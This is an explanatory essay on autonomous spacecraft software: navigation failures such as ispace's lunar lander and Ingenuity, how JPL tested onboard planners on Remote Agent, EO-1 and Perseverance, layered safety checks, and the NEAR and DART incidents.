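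On 20 October 2020, the spacecraft touched Bennu within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt, as *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* reports. The flight tested the navigation but not the retreat, which was not needed.

Japan's Hayabusa2 used an artificial landmark at the asteroid Ryugu in 2019. It dropped a reflective ball on the surface, lit it with a flash, and used its camera to steer to a chosen spot nearby. A bright marker is easier to recognise than a boulder, but the team had to measure where the ball had come to rest relative to the landing site.

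### A correct altitude rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because the lander's software rejected a correct measurement. The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and checked the estimate with a laser rangefinder. The estimate and the rangefinder reading had agreed early in the descent, according to SpaceNews.

The landing site was inside Atlas crater. ispace (2023) found that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over the rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high. Moon Monday confirms that the ground had dropped away, so the reading was correct. But the software was designed to reject altitudes that differed too much from its estimate, in case the rangefinder broke. It treated the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

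A common form of this check rejects a measurement when:

|z − x| > k√(P + R)

The symbols are the same as in the Kalman filter, and engineers choose k, often about 3. Suppose a lander estimates its altitude as 8,000 metres, with an uncertainty of 100 metres, and its rangefinder is accurate to 10 metres. If k is 3, the limit is about 300 metres. A reading of 11,000 metres differs from the estimate by 3,000 metres, so the software rejects it.

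If ispace's check worked this way, the earlier agreement would have made it stricter, because a filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks as measurements confirm its estimate. After a rejection, that uncertainty should grow until the check accepts measurements again, but this doesn't help if the filter underestimates its error.

At the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned. It estimated its altitude as zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. The cliff accounts for only 3 kilometres of that error. The rest presumably built up while the lander was navigating without its rangefinder.

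The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. At less than 1 metre per second, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground from 5 kilometres. A fall from that height on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at more than 120 metres per second.

ispace traced the problem partly to a late change of landing site, made after the critical design review that ended in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the company considered Atlas a more interesting destination. ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but concluded that they did not adequately represent the terrain along the route. A simulation that included the height of the rim could have revealed the conflict between the rangefinder and the check.

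### Ingenuity over bland sand

The Ingenuity helicopter, which Perseverance carried to Mars, failed because its camera could not provide the measurement it needed. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025) describes a Kalman filter that combined data from motion sensors, an altimeter and a downward-looking camera. The software had no map to match the camera's images against, so it used a form of visual odometry, as Perseverance does, to work out how fast the helicopter was moving.

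Engineers designed this system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. On its 70th flight, in December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Its chief engineer said the navigation system was starting to have trouble on that flight. On the next flight, the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity was moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second when it touched down, five times the speed it was designed for, SpaceNews reports, but it showed no apparent damage.

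The team then planned a short vertical hop, partly to locate the helicopter. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes this flight, Ingenuity's 72nd, on 18 January 2024. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

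Without the camera, a helicopter can estimate its sideways speed only by adding up its measured accelerations, and small errors grow quickly. If its tilt estimate is wrong by 1 degree, it counts part of Mars's gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is wrong by nearly 0.8 metres per second, more than Ingenuity was designed to tolerate at touchdown.

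JPL's investigators concluded that Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple at high sideways speed, then pitched and rolled so abruptly that its fast-spinning blades bent beyond their limits and snapped. They could not rule out other sequences. For example, the blades may have been weakened by age or by the previous landing and broken just before touchdown. However, the main explanation and the hard landing on Flight 71 both involve a failure of the camera navigation.

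Perseverance had similar trouble on bland ground later that year, but planners could relax its checks and let it drive on over firm soil.

### Low Sun at the lunar south pole

Long shadows make it harder to match descent pictures to a map. Near the Moon's poles, the Sun stays close to the horizon, far below the 25 degrees that LVS required on Mars, so the same crater can look quite different from one day to the next.

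The American lander Athena, which also navigated with cameras, attempted a landing there in March 2025. It came down 160 kilometres from the south pole and tipped over, according to Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026). TRT World's *Private Japanese lunar lander heads toward a touchdown in the moon's far* describes it as a tall, spindly lander that ended up in a crater and stopped working within hours. The outcome shows how little room for error the terrain allows, but it does not by itself show that the camera navigation failed, because a tall lander can tip over on a slope even at the intended point.

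China's Chang'e-7 should provide a clearer test. The Planetary Society's *Chang’e-7* gives the required landing accuracy as better than 100 metres, compared with several kilometres for earlier Chang'e landers. It lists the rim of Shackleton crater, at the Moon's south pole, as the preferred site. China has postponed the launch to 2027.

### Distrusting a sensor without a safe mode

When a measurement and an estimate disagree, either can be wrong, and the software has to select which to use. A loose check accepts bad data, as optical AutoNav's did with a cosmic ray at Braille, and a strict one can reject good data, as ispace's did. Changing the threshold reduces one error but makes the other more likely, so engineers need more evidence to distinguish good data from bad. LVS could compare up to 150 landmarks in one picture and reject those that disagreed with the majority. ispace's lander could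 have used a height map of its route to predict the jump at the rim.

If its navigation data conflict, a spacecraft in cruise can enter safe mode while people investigate. A lander has to keep acting on some estimate, because it will crash if it stops controlling its descent and run out of fuel if it hovers for too long. Its designers must therefore decide beforehand what it will use if its best source fails.

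Perseverance's designers kept the landing system that had worked for Curiosity and added terrain-relative navigation through a simple interface that, in Johnson's words, "does no harm". If LVS had found no position, the rover could still have landed, though with a greater risk of coming down among the hazards. Ingenuity had no comparable fallback, because its emergency response was to land, and landing required the speed estimate it had just lost.

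## Testing software whose choices cannot be listed in advance

A team that sends a spacecraft a fixed command sequence can rehearse it, because the simulator and the spacecraft run the same commands at the same times. When an onboard planner chooses the commands, the team can rehearse only examples of what might happen. If a plan has five activities, and each can end on time, end early or fail, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of outcomes. Ten activities give 59,049 and 20 give about 3.5 billion, without counting variations in temperature or battery charge.

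Perseverance's scheduler makes a new schedule about 16 times a sol. If each run could turn out in only two ways, a sol would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible versions. The mission's main software simulator runs up to eight times faster than real time, so simulating one sol takes about three hours. Simulating every version, one after another, would take 23 years.

The results are also hard to judge because many plans can achieve the same goals, so engineers cannot compare a planner's output with a single right answer. They have to check whether each plan obeys the spacecraft's rules and achieves the goals.

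### Remote Agent's test beds

Tests on the most realistic equipment were slow and scarce. Bernard and colleagues report that the Remote Agent team managed only ten in four weeks on the Hotbench, a test bed built partly from spare flight hardware. The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper systems, some of which could skip through idle time and finish a six-day scenario in under an hour. These were the main test beds:

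| Test bed | Equipment | Ready | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | Ordinary computer and a simple simulator | August 1997 | 269 planner tests, for each of six releases |
| Babybed | Faster processor than the spacecraft's and a simple simulator | February 1998 | More than 300, for each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor and the real flight software | November 1998 | 10 |
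| Hotbench | Flight spares and simulators | March 1999 | 10, for each of two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight spares and simulators | April 1999 | 2 |

By these counts, fewer than one run in 100 included the real flight software. The team considered this acceptable because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with every test bed. That is a good argument for trusting tests of which repair Remote Agent would choose for a stuck valve, for example, but a weaker one for trusting tests of timing, and the deadlock in flight was a timing error.

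The team chose test cases by starting from the scenario it expected to fly and varying the goals, the timing of the fault and the flight software's responses. Engineers had no quick way to write new scenarios, so to test a thruster failure during a turn, they had to run the usual scenario for six hours until the first turn began.

Software checked the resulting commands against the mission's flight rules, and specialists in each subsystem read the records of normal runs. An automatic tool could run all the Babybed tests in about a week, but people still had to analyse the results.

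It was easier to test whether Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft than whether it planned well. Controllers or the onboard fault protection could shut it down with one command, so it could do harm only by sending a bad command or by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity. The team tested the danger of overuse by making Remote Agent run a script that used up those resources.

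Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years. From January 1999, a board had to approve each fix, because a late change could introduce a new error that nobody had time to find. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. In those cases the team usually left the known bug in place and planned the flight to avoid it.

### A failure that needs three causes

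The planner's test generator combined unusual values two at a time, so it could miss failures that depended on three. Bernard and colleagues describe one that depended on how long the engine took to start, how long the spacecraft took to turn to the first asteroid, and how soon the next imaging period began.

In a simplified version, the planner fails only when the start-up and the turn are both long and the imaging is soon. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

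| Engine start-up | Turn | Imaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Late | Plan found |
| Short | Long | Soon | Plan found |
| Long | Short | Soon | Plan found |
| Long | Long | Late | Plan found |

All four succeed, and the combination that fails is not among them.

The team used a different method for the final two-day scenario. A fault could force Remote Agent to make a new plan at any of the scenario's 172,800 seconds. Engineers studied the model and found 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, for example because an imaging session no longer fitted. They wrote 88 tests for times at, near or between those moments. The tests revealed two new bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of start times, or 14 minutes in total, and the team prepared a procedure for that case.

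These 88 tests covered the possible start times far better than 88 random ones would have. But the engineers had to find the 25 moments by hand. Any change to the model could have shifted those moments, so the engineers used the method only after they had stopped changing the planner.

### Random variations on EO-1

JPL listed 38 parameters that could affect the planning software on the EO-1 satellite, such as whether an instrument cover was open and when a target came into view. With only two values each, these parameters have 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations. A test run took two hours, and the two-month test period allowed time for about 2,400 runs.

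Engineers gave each parameter five values, from the lowest extreme to the highest. Changing one parameter at a time took about 150 cases. The 38 parameters form 703 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 17,575 combinations in total. Each run sets all 38 parameters, so it tests 703 of these combinations at once. JPL planned to cover them all in fewer than 100 runs.

Nearly all these cases contained something abnormal, so they were of little use for testing ordinary days. To test those, JPL drew values at random from bell curves centred on the expected values, with about 95 percent of the draws inside the acceptable range. In another set of tests, the simulator also changed values while the software was running or added an unexpected event.

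Random tests rarely produce the three-way combinations that pair tests miss. If each of three unusual values appears independently in 5 percent of runs, all three appear together about once in 8,000 runs. That is more than three times the number of runs JPL could fit in.

Software checked the tests for crashes, broken constraints and missed goals, but evaluating the results and repeating old tests after changes still took two-thirds of the available time.

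JPL also relied on several layers of protection in case the tests missed something. *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues) gives the example of an instrument that could overheat if it stayed on too long. Operators checked that an "off" command followed every "on" command in time. The planner, CASPER, put both commands in the same activity. The executive, SCL, had a rule to switch the instrument off, and so did the satellite's original fault protection. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) also presents these redundant safeguards as part of the design's safety.

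The layers were not fully independent, because engineers generated many of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two consistent, but it could also copy a mistake in the model into the checks, a weakness the original fault protection did not have.

### One observation at a time in orbit

JPL gave the software control of EO-1 in small steps. Cloud detection ran on board first, and then the satellite carried out commands that CASPER had produced on the ground. For the early tests of full onboard control, engineers uploaded the software several days ahead and left it idle while the satellite took other pictures using ordinary timed commands. The software then handled the test observation, and afterward the engineers restarted the processor with its original software.

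Engineers ran each scenario several times on a ground copy of the flight computer before running it on the satellite. They then compared the number of repairs CASPER made to its plan in orbit, and the time of every command, with the ground results. A difference could reveal a wrong assumption even when the satellite had taken the picture successfully.

The formal requirement was five successes for each of four functions, but they did not have to be consecutive. One retargeting test failed when the processor reset. Even five successes in a row would have left room for a true failure rate of up to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The months of routine use that followed were much stronger evidence of reliability. Flights before, during and after the formal tests, which ran from January to May 2004, also exposed errors that the ground tests had missed:

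| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | The processor reset while recording an image | The new software delayed a memory-checking task that the system treated as critical |
| April 2004 | The processor reset, stopping the autonomy software for several days | The software sent more commands than a memory buffer could hold |
| July 2004 | SCL refused to start a planned transmission | Its model required the transmitter's voltage to be correct before the transmitter was on |
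| February 2005 | CASPER kept deleting planned images, and the mission lost 11 | An attempt to separate two overlapping images left the satellite in a state CASPER could not correct |

The most instructive error involved the transmitter. The voltage reading meant nothing until the transmitter was on, so the model's condition on that reading could never hold at the right moment. The ground test bed had no transmitter, and its simulator always supplied the voltage of one that was already on. The simulator's mistake hid the model's, so thousands more tests on that simulator would not have revealed the problem.

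Test beds also produced false alarms. In several ground tests, the test bed's version of the satellite's main computer reset when the autonomy software started a transmission. Ordinary ground commands caused the same reset on the test bed, and the transmission worked in orbit.

The layers of protection proved useful in June 2005. JPL had patched the scheduling software after the February failure, but two overlapping images caused another error. This time CASPER opened the instrument covers without planning to close them. Before the next turn, SCL detected the open covers and closed them before letting the satellite move.

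### Testing one capability at a time

EO-1's tests mostly followed whole scenarios. In a 2025 JPL talk, Kevin Reich and Steve Chien argue that this would not have been enough for Perseverance's Onboard Planner (OBP), because a rover is more complex than EO-1 and its activities and surroundings are less predictable. In the test campaign that began in October 2021, JPL concentrated on individual capabilities, such as heating, sleep or the dependence of one activity on another.

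*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes a test with four activities, A to D, in which B runs too long to leave time for C. If D requires C to have finished, OBP also drops D. If D requires C either to have finished or not to be on the schedule, D goes ahead. The second rule keeps the activities in order without letting one cancellation remove the rest of the plan. Because the engineers had written down the expected result for each rule, they could judge the schedule without knowing the best possible one.

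Most tests ran on a simulator that contained all the rover's flight software but none of its hardware. Others used real flight computers. Heating caused several of the most serious problems, which engineers reproduced by feeding the software false temperatures.

The team also converted real plans from sols 100 to 600 into plans for OBP. These plans supplied actual durations, temperatures and battery levels, so JPL dropped its formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have drawn such values at random. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if OBP had been in use from landing.

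Real data are better than guesses about conditions on Mars, but they cover only what had happened by then. People had also written the old plans for fixed start times, so the plans could not show what mistakes the same people would make when writing for a scheduler that moves activities.

Parjan and Gaines distinguish verification, which checks whether software meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs behind that specification. Tests of the whole system revealed a validation problem. The original specification was too limited because plans for several sols needed more activities than JPL had expected, so the team brought forward the "hopper" of waiting activities.

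An earlier count for the first release gave 32 groups of tests, 154 requirements and 57 anomalies. Reich and Chien later reported 35 groups, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items, and 59 problem reports. The number of requirements fell while the numbers of groups and problems rose, so the requirements were presumably counted differently. Remote Agent's campaign had about three times as many test cases as OBP's, but OBP's engineers could link each test case to particular requirements and see which requirements still lacked evidence.

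### Proving that the scheduler stops

Testing cannot rule out the possibility that some untested plan would make a scheduler run forever. JPL therefore proved that OBP always finishes by showing that the size of the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. A plan file can hold at most 100 activities from the team, and OBP never goes back to move one it has placed. The timelines it searches have a limited number of entries, which limits the number of intervals it has to check.

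The original heating calculation did not fit this argument. It used root finding, which starts with a guess and adjusts it until the error is small enough. The number of guesses depends on the data, and in some cases the method may never reach an answer. The lookup table that replaced it gives the heating time in a single step.

JPL also derived a formula for how the amount of calculation grows. It has this form:

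work = an + bn² + [8 + 128(1 + p)³]n³

Here n is the number of activities and p is the number of preheating periods. The values a and b depend on p and on details such as the number of timelines. If n doubles and everything else stays the same, the last term becomes eight times as large. The analysis showed that the timelines that track battery energy contributed most to the running time. It also pointed to a faster way of handling them that would have required more complex code.

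The formula gives the number of steps in a run, but OBP shares its processor with other software, so the run can still finish late. JPL aimed for an estimated 30 seconds per run, with a limit of 60, and restricted how often OBP could run so that other software would get enough processor time.

A second model, based on measured runs, predicted the length of the next run from the number of activities, the expected heating and the length of the previous run. It was meant to adjust OBP's commit window, but JPL left it out of the flight software and kept the window fixed. This made the rover slightly less efficient but gave the engineers one less variable to test.

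The proof applies to the algorithm and does not show that the schedules are safe or that programmers coded the algorithm correctly. Static analysis checks code, without running it, for errors such as reading past the end of a list. It can find them in parts of the program that tests rarely reach, but it would not detect a wrong heating time in a table, because the code that reads the table is valid. JPL used other tools to check for memory errors during tests and to record which lines of code had run, although a line that works with one temperature can still give a bad result with another.

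### From the Earth twin to Mars

In July and November 2022, engineers ran OBP on Perseverance's twin on Earth, which could drive, take pictures and use its arm. From February to May 2023, weekly walkthroughs introduced the scientists to the new way of planning. Three short trials on Mars between May and July each demonstrated basic functions. In August, the team returned to the twin for an operational readiness test, the last check of the software and the procedures for using it.

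The trials on Mars were important because heating had been difficult to get right, and a rover loses heat differently on Earth. They also limited the consequences of a mistake, since the team could return to fixed sequences after each trial.

Chien reports that more than 150 staff completed a training course of seven sessions and over ten hours of material before regular use began in October 2023. An error on EO-1 in November 2004 had shown why training matters. Operators followed an upload procedure that contained two different memory addresses, and CASPER received a file of random values instead of its goals. CASPER kept its existing plan, but testing its scheduling could not have prevented the error.

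By February 2025, the team had recorded six OBP anomalies in flight, compared with 59 problem reports from testing. By September, OBP had run 384 plans without an anomaly that forced a return to fixed sequences. If each plan were an independent trial, the estimated chance of such an anomaly would be below about 0.8 percent per plan. This estimate assumes that future plans resemble past ones and that the software stays the same. Engineers repeated a large share of the earlier tests when new flight software came out during the test campaign.

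### Programs that learn from examples

A neural network that recognises clouds has no written rule for what a cloud looks like, so engineers cannot find its boundary cases by reading the program, the way they could with Remote Agent's model. They can measure its accuracy on pictures it did not learn from, but the result holds only for pictures similar to those in the test. The first cloud classifier for CogniSAT-6's forward view, for example, had trouble with pictures taken at a steep angle.

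Mathematics can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs. For example, if one unit in a network calculates max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation through every layer gives limits on the final answer. If those limits guarantee that the "cloud" score stays above the "clear" score, no input in that range can change the label.

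These limits tend to become looser with each layer, because the calculation ignores how the values are related. This kind of proof also covers only small changes to a particular picture, and nobody can write down a range that contains every picture of a cloud and nothing else.

Another approach is to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. Researchers proposed a neural network to sort Perseverance's possible paths. Its mistakes can waste time, but each path still has to pass the original safety test. JPL similarly ran Claude's draft routes through its rover simulation before sending them to Mars in December 2025.

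The 2026 model that predicts wheel slip from images is harder to check this way. Loose sand can look firm, and the rover's height map does not show the difference. The rover can measure the slip only after it drives onto the sand.

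## How much authority missions grant, and why

No test campaign can cover every choice that onboard software might make, so missions also limit what the software may choose.

| System | What it may decide | What it may not decide | What can overrule it | How it is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Which activities meet its goals, when they happen, and how to repair some faults | Its goals, or anything beyond the ion engine, camera, pointing and some power switches | Conventional fault protection | One command from Earth or from fault protection |
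| EO-1 experiment | Which requested images to take, when to transmit data, and whether to photograph a listed site again | Orbit changes, wheel momentum, and follow-up sites that nobody has uploaded | Checks in SCL, then the satellite's fault protection | Restarting one processor returns the satellite to timed commands |
| Rover AutoNav | The path between waypoints | The waypoints and the forbidden areas | Limits on tilt and slip that stop the drive | Planners send their own path |
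| AEGIS | Which rock to measure and where to aim | The preferred features, laser pattern and time limit | Flight software that blocks dangerous commands | Planners leave it out of the plan |
| Onboard Planner (OBP) | When activities run, when the rover heats and sleeps, and which optional activities fit | The activities, their priorities and time windows, and the lowest battery charge | The rover's fault protection | The team sends fixed sequences |
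| Encounter guidance | Where to point, which bright spot is the target, and how to correct the course | The target and, on Deep Space 1, the periods for thrusting | Fault protection, which engineers usually relax for an encounter | At a preset time, such as 2.5 minutes before DART's impact |

The number of choices software makes is a poor measure of how much a mission risks by relying on it. OBP makes far more choices than SMART Nav did, but a bad one usually loses an observation. SMART Nav had one target and a few ways to steer toward it, and a mistake could have made the whole mission fail.

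An off switch also helps only if the spacecraft can operate without the software. A rover can park, and EO-1 could go back to timed commands. Switching SMART Nav off an hour before impact would have left people on Earth to find Dimorphos and steer the spacecraft toward it.

### Four checks on one turn

On EO-1, engineers enforced the same safety rule in as many layers as they could. Besides the overheating instrument described earlier, Chien and colleagues give the example of sunlight entering an instrument through its open covers:

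| Layer | Check | Likely cost when the check stops a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Verify where the satellite will point while the covers are open | Staff time |
| CASPER (planner) | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed | A change of plan |
| SCL (executive) | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open | Perhaps one image |
| Fault protection | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and the satellite points near the Sun | All observations until people intervene |

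The planner, CASPER, checks the spacecraft's predicted state at the start of the turn. The executive, SCL, checks the actual state at that moment, so it can catch a cover that failed to close. Operators sometimes disabled the last check for turns in the Earth's shadow, which made the earlier checks more important.

Many of SCL's checks came from CASPER's model, so the two layers could miss the same mistakes. If each of the three automatic layers missed one mistake in 100 independently of the others, all three would miss one in a million. If SCL and CASPER always failed together, that rate would rise to one in 10,000.

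The autonomy software also ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the one that controlled the satellite. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* that this meant a software failure would generally lose only images.

### Testing the reasons for caution

A spacecraft is expensive and usually the only one of its kind. EO-1 cost more than $100 million, and replacing a lost planetary mission may mean waiting years for the planets to line up again. This justifies strict checks on any command that could damage the spacecraft, but it is a weaker reason to stop software from choosing between two images when either choice is safe. The potential loss also shrinks as a mission achieves its goals. By early 2004, EO-1 had made more than 5,000 observations against an original target of 1,000, so NASA was risking a satellite that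 had already done its main job.

Engineers can often repair a spacecraft's software by radio. According to Chien and colleagues, correcting a model on EO-1 took a new file and a restart, while uploading a major software release took three weeks. But on most spacecraft, nobody can replace lost fuel or repair damaged hardware. That is a good reason to limit autonomous software's control over thrusters and moving parts, but a weaker reason to limit its control over the order in which a rover takes pictures.

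Testing is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. The EO-1 mission had only one small test bed of limited realism, so the autonomy team paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones, the last of which took a year to become fully usable. Exhaustive tests of later versions took months and found little, and the team began testing mainly what it had changed.

The testing that a new function requires complicates the argument for waiting until late in a mission to use it. Although a failure would then put less of the mission at risk, the function would have less time to provide enough benefit to justify the testing.

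Operators also need to predict what the software will do and explain it afterward. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that Perseverance can seem to disobey the laws of physics, because the onboard planner's heating calculations contain workarounds that operators cannot see. Experienced operators expected the planner to save heat or waking time, but it usually starts each activity as early as it can. The team taught them to expect this nine times out of ten and built a ground tool that adjusts the time windows to save energy. Training and better tools can therefore make the software easier to predict and explain without reducing its authority.

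When EO-1's recorder switched off in November 2003 while the spacecraft was taking an image, the joint team listed the tests it would run and agreed to resume after three weeks, even without a full explanation. It found the cause after two and a half weeks.

In January 2005, CASPER crashed while the satellite was apparently idle. By then CASPER had worked for about a year and taken 800 images, and the operators suggested waiting only two weeks. The engineers traced the crash to a new program that wrote its results into CASPER's memory. Over time, the operators were often more willing to take risks with the software than some of its developers were.

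Some staff had a more personal reason for caution. Even operators who trusted the software completely could oppose it because it might eliminate their jobs. Sherwood and colleagues report that automation cut the yearly cost of planning and writing sequences from $800,000 to $200,000 by reducing personnel.

Suppose new software raises a mission's output by 10 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of losing the spacecraft at the start. The expected output is 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 times the original, a gain of almost 9 percent. A manager might still refuse the software if they would get little credit for the gain and most of the blame for the loss.

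This motive is hard to confirm, because managers have little reason to write it down. It also did not always prevail, since Deep Space 1's managers let Remote Agent run again without a patch three days after its deadlock. But the EO-1 team treated acceptance as a problem separate from safety. Sherwood and colleagues call it a "political" risk, and they paid scientists to help develop the software so that those scientists would recommend it to others.

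### NEAR's lost day

On 20 December 1998, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft began a 15-minute engine burn to catch up with the asteroid Eros. Its software stopped the burn in less than a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the official review board's report, traced the abort to a safety limit that was too strict.

The limit on sideways acceleration was 0.10 metres per second squared, and the engine's normal start-up jolt probably exceeded 0.15. The software averaged only four readings, covering 0.04 seconds, so a brief jolt could trip the limit. Engineers had recorded a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time the engine had fired, but had not recognised its importance.

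The abort alone would have delayed the mission. But the command script that people had written for an aborted burn was missing a command, which made the spacecraft start turning abnormally. Contact ended 37 seconds after the abort. Radio signals took 20 minutes and 42 seconds to reach Earth, so when controllers saw the burn stop, NEAR had already been silent for 20 minutes.

The spacecraft stayed silent for 27 hours, during which it fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. It also carried out 15 momentum dumps, in which thrusters fire so that the reaction wheels can slow down. Falling voltage switched off the data recorder and erased the detailed record of events. The software eventually steadied the spacecraft with its solar panels facing the Sun.

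Hoffman and colleagues found that fault protection had identified the problem correctly and taken its pre-approved actions. Those actions kept the battery from draining completely but did not end the tumbling quickly, and they may have prolonged the recovery. The board ran more than 128 simulations on copies of the flight processors and could not reproduce the whole event. According to the simulations, the same actions should have ended the problem quickly. The board found software errors that could have made matters worse, but those errors did not fully explain what happened.

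NEAR reached Eros 13 months late, with enough fuel for its original mission but almost no margin. It then orbited the asteroid for a year (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

The board's report calls NEAR's onboard recovery software "autonomy", but the software did not plan. It followed fixed rules, and people had written and reviewed its responses beforehand. The incident is therefore poor evidence for keeping planners off spacecraft. It is better evidence that a response can be predictable at each step and still have unpredictable results when it repeats for hours.

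### DART's collision

NASA's 2005 Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART), unrelated to the later asteroid mission, gave software more freedom and failed in a simpler way. The spacecraft was to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* says the first eight hours after launch on 15 April went as planned, although controllers noticed problems with the navigation system.

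Incorrect navigation data then made DART fire its thrusters too often. It ran out of nitrogen gas during the approach and could not avoid a low-speed collision, according to the official findings reported in SpaceDaily's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap* (2006). The $110 million mission lasted less than 11 hours.

The investigators traced the failure to how the software was developed. *NASA Finally (Sort of) Releases DART Failure Report* (Cowing, 2006) quotes their finding that an inexperienced design team had rejected expert advice because it thought following it was risky. They also blamed poor integration of the whole system, and schedule pressure that led to inadequate testing of a late change. The board's chairman told SpaceNews that there was "not one single cause".

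*NASA Releases DART Accident Report Summary* (2006) calls the spacecraft a low-cost, high-risk demonstrator and says export rules kept the full report secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check the investigators' reasoning in detail.

DART is a much better argument for caution than NEAR. NASA let DART's software fire thrusters close to another satellite before anyone had adequately tested its navigation. A wrong decision by EO-1's planner usually wasted an image, but DART's errors used up the thruster gas it needed to avoid the other satellite.

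### What caution costs

It is easy to underestimate how much work a rover loses to caution, because missions rarely investigate an idle hour as they would a collision. Spirit and Opportunity never received an onboard scheduler. Curiosity's designers considered one and left it out, so the rover often could not use the time left when activities finished early.

Caution was not the only reason, because the computers on Spirit and Opportunity were too limited for EO-1's planner.

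More distant targets may never be visited if each mission has to wait for the previous one to arrive. *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, the 2026 roadmap by Ono and colleagues, argues that NASA's usual approach of sending a series of increasingly complex missions cannot work in the outer Solar System. The approach suited Mars, which 22 NASA missions have explored, because the trip takes six to eight months and a launch opportunity comes every 26 months. Reaching Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so five missions sent one after another would spend 50 years travelling.

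Ono and colleagues want to fit the whole series into one mission. The spacecraft would begin with simple, low-risk tasks, such as taking pictures from orbit, and attempt harder ones as it learned about its surroundings. Engineers would "test-while-you-fly", checking some abilities only when the mission was about to need them. Ono and colleagues compare this to assessing a pilot, who has to perform acceptably within set limits but not in every situation.

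One weakness of the comparison is that examiners have seen many pilots pass tests and then fly safely, while a one-off spacecraft has no such record. Ono and colleagues also concede that testing in flight does not suit short, irreversible events such as flybys, where the software must be right the first time. Yet one of their three mission concepts is a flyby of Neptune and its moon Triton. Practising on other targets along the way, as SMART Nav did with Europa, would help but could not reproduce surprises at Triton.

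Supporters of gradual adoption can cite Perseverance as a success. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, credits the gradual approach with increasing the rover's autonomy without sacrificing science or ease of operation in the short term. Ono and colleagues also want to proceed in steps. The disagreement is over missions that cannot return to an older method or wait for people to approve the next step.

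### MAPGEN, a planner that stayed on Earth

For Spirit and Opportunity, NASA used a planner descended from Remote Agent's but kept it on the ground. Hazelrig and colleagues describe the tool, MAPGEN, as a version of JPL's activity-planning program APGEN with the Europa planner from NASA's Ames Research Center inside it. People entered constraints in a separate editor, and the planner helped build a plan that obeyed them. People then edited and approved the plan before the rover received any commands.

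Flexible start times suit planning that people and software share. Suppose a plan has a panorama at 12:00 and a measurement that must start at least 40 minutes later. If a scientist moves the panorama to 12:30, propagation moves the measurement's earliest start to 13:10. If the measurement has to start by 13:00, the software can report the conflict, and people can decide which activity matters more.

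MAPGEN searched for plans and checked constraints, but people reviewed and approved each plan before the sol began. A bad suggestion therefore wasted staff time rather than putting the rover at risk. Because the plan was approved in advance, the planner could not use the time left over when a drive ended early.

Perseverance's team prepared for the rover's onboard planner (OBP) with a similar arrangement. Since landing, the team has used a ground planner called Copilot, which uses the same scheduling algorithms as OBP. The team therefore had two and a half years to observe how such a scheduler behaved before the rover used one by itself.

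### How authority grew on Perseverance

The first trial of OBP on Mars lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved no machinery. It showed that OBP could start activities early or late, stop one that ran too long, and be switched off. The second trial added radio contacts, sleep and heating. In the third, OBP ran real activities for a whole sol.

The team began planning by constraints on 25 August 2023 and gave OBP control on 5 October. It had also agreed on criteria for when it would consider returning to fixed sequences, several of which protected the staff's working day as much as the rover. A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day, but several one-sol plans in a row that each took eight hours or more would lead to a review. So would a simulator problem that left some commands unchecked. The rule for heating was stricter, in that any odd behaviour on the rover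 would probably be enough.

At release, the team rated OBP as riskier than the old method, which had been used for decades. By March 2025, it rated the two as equally risky. Once operators trusted OBP, the team's main goal for Simple Planner became lifting the first release's restrictions, such as the fixed order of activities. All the features the team wanted were available by May 2024.

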